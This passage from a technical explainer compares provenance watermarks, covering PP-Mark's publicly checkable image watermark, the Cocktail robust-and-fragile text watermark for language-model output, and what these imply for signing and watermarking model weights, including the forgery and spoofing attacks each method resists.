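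4. The generator publishes *b* with a zero-knowledge proof that *b* comes from the secret key and that the noise at the 32 positions follows from *b*.

A verifier runs the generation process approximately backward to estimate the starting noise, then scores how well that noise fits the sign pattern. A high enough score is sufficient for the quick check, but the full check also requires a valid proof for the exact pixels being checked.

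The proof covers only a sample of the 1,000 positions, like the partial rebuilding of quantized files described earlier. The sample has about a 1.3% chance of missing every wrong position if 125 are wrong, but about a 72% chance if only ten are, so the proof alone often misses small deviations.

Ko and Kim compared the checks on 100 images per attack. In the first two attacks, the forger had stolen the key that signs the image's metadata, but not *k*. The table shows how many forgeries passed.

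| Attack | Metadata signature | Signature and score | PP-Mark, quick check | PP-Mark, full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try 10,000 values of *b* until one fits the image | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign an image that has no watermark | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adjust an image with full access to the detector | Not tested | Not tested | 76% | 0% |

The attack in the last row succeeded every time against six other watermarks. The first row shows that adding a watermark score to a signature can achieve nothing if the forger is allowed to choose which pattern to look for.

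The theorem behind PP-Mark covers only forgers who don't have *k*. A dishonest company that has *k* could apparently take an unmarked picture and try different random seeds until one produced a fitting pattern. About 0.7% of random patterns pass, so this would take around 140 attempts. The proof would still be valid because it doesn't show that the picture came from that noise. Verifiers could prevent this by raising the threshold for the full check above 2.47, since the watermarked originals from Stable Diffusion 2.1 all scored at least 17.4.

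Ko and Kim acknowledge that if users trust the signer, an ordinary signature over the image's hash is simpler and is enough to verify exact integrity. PP-Mark's score also works on altered images. It detected the watermark in 94 of 100 images after heavy JPEG compression and in 87 of 100 after cropping, while the image signature failed on all of them. The full check, however, works only on the original pixels. Creating the 2.81 MB proof is projected to take 17 seconds.

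### Two watermarks in one text

People often copy text without the file it came from, so a detached signature is easily lost. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with Australian, Canadian and British agencies, calls text the least tested medium for Content Credentials. A robust watermark stays in the text but allows piggyback spoofing, in which someone changes a few important words in a watermarked answer and the detector still attributes it to the original model. The secretly altered copy of the example model relies on the same weakness.

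*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a robust and a fragile watermark, each with its own key, in a method called Cocktail. Both watermarks use random "green" lists of tokens, as KGW does. The robust watermark's lists depend on the previous token, so an edit disturbs only the lists right next to it, while the fragile watermark's lists depend on all the preceding text, so an edit changes every later list.

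For each new token, Cocktail adjusts the model's probabilities in 30 rounds, divided between the two watermarks. One round changes the probability *p*(*x*) of token *x* to

*p*′(*x*) = (1 + *g*(*x*) − *q*) *p*(*x*),

where *g*(*x*) is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and *q* is the total probability of the green tokens. Suppose the model would choose "good" with probability 60% and "fine" with 40%. If only "good" is green, its probability rises to 84%. If only "fine" is green, the probability of "good" falls to 36%. If both or neither are green, nothing changes. These four cases are equally likely, so the average for "good" is still 60%, and the watermark doesn't favor either word overall.

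The detector counts green tokens separately for each key:

| Robust watermark | Fragile watermark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Intact |
| Present | Absent | Tampered |
| Absent | Not considered | No watermark |

Feng and colleagues tested Cocktail on two small language models, with edits that replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens or reversed a text's sentiment. At a 1% false alarm rate, it detected 89.5% to 100% of the tampered texts, while four ordinary robust watermarks detected at most 23.1%. After paraphrasing, Cocktail could still attribute 79% to 92% of texts to the model, similar to the other methods.

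An edit in the last sentence is harder to detect because few fragile lists come after it. An accurate quotation from the middle of an answer would presumably look tampered with, since the text before it is missing.

The experiments also included Bileve, which hides a digital signature in the text. Its signature check failed on 91.1% of unmodified texts because software had to split each text into tokens again before checking it, and the new tokens often differed from the ones the model had produced. Embedding the signature also raised the text's perplexity to 62.2, compared with 10.3 for Cocktail. Cocktail avoids the token problem by ignoring differences that readers can't see, such as invisible characters and lookalike letters.

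### Lessons for model weights

Checking for contradictions between the signature and the watermark works for AI images partly because different parties control them. An image generator adds the watermark, and someone else signs the picture later. With model weights, the publisher usually controls both.

The closest equivalent for models is a company signing a fine-tuned model as its own work without mentioning the original. If the weights contain another publisher's watermark, it contradicts the company's claim and reveals the omission. A model hub could check for such watermarks at upload if publishers trusted it with their detection keys. Impersonating the publisher with an edited copy of its model is easier than passing off an AI image as a photograph, because the impersonator doesn't have to remove the watermark.

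Watermarks are less useful for recovering a missing signature on a model than on media, because mirror sites often keep model files unchanged and a user can look up the original by its hash. For a quantized or fine-tuned copy, a watermark could lead investigators to the publisher's release. They could then compare the two sets of weights directly, much as a media verifier compares a picture with its stored fingerprint. Thakur and Khoury's similarity test would detect an unrelated model with a copied watermark, and it needs no secret key when the original weights are public.

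PP-Mark hashes an image's pixels instead of its file, and Cocktail works from a standardized version of the text. A model publisher could similarly sign a hash of the weights' numerical values in a fixed order and number format. That signature would still verify after a change of file format that left the values intact, but not after quantization. The publisher would also need the ordinary file signature to protect the chat template and other files.

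The detection rates for images and text are weak evidence about how well watermarks would work in weights. Fine-tuning is meant to change what a model does, unlike image compression, which is meant to leave the picture looking the same. People verifying media also often have only an altered copy, so they need a mark that reveals tampering. Someone with a model's complete files can detect any change by checking the hashes, without Cocktail's 1% false alarm rate.

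PP-Mark's method of public checking is also hard to apply to model weights. PP-Mark can publish the information needed to find a watermark because every image gets a new pattern. All copies of a released model contain the same pattern, so publishing that information would expose every copy to the removal and forgery described earlier.
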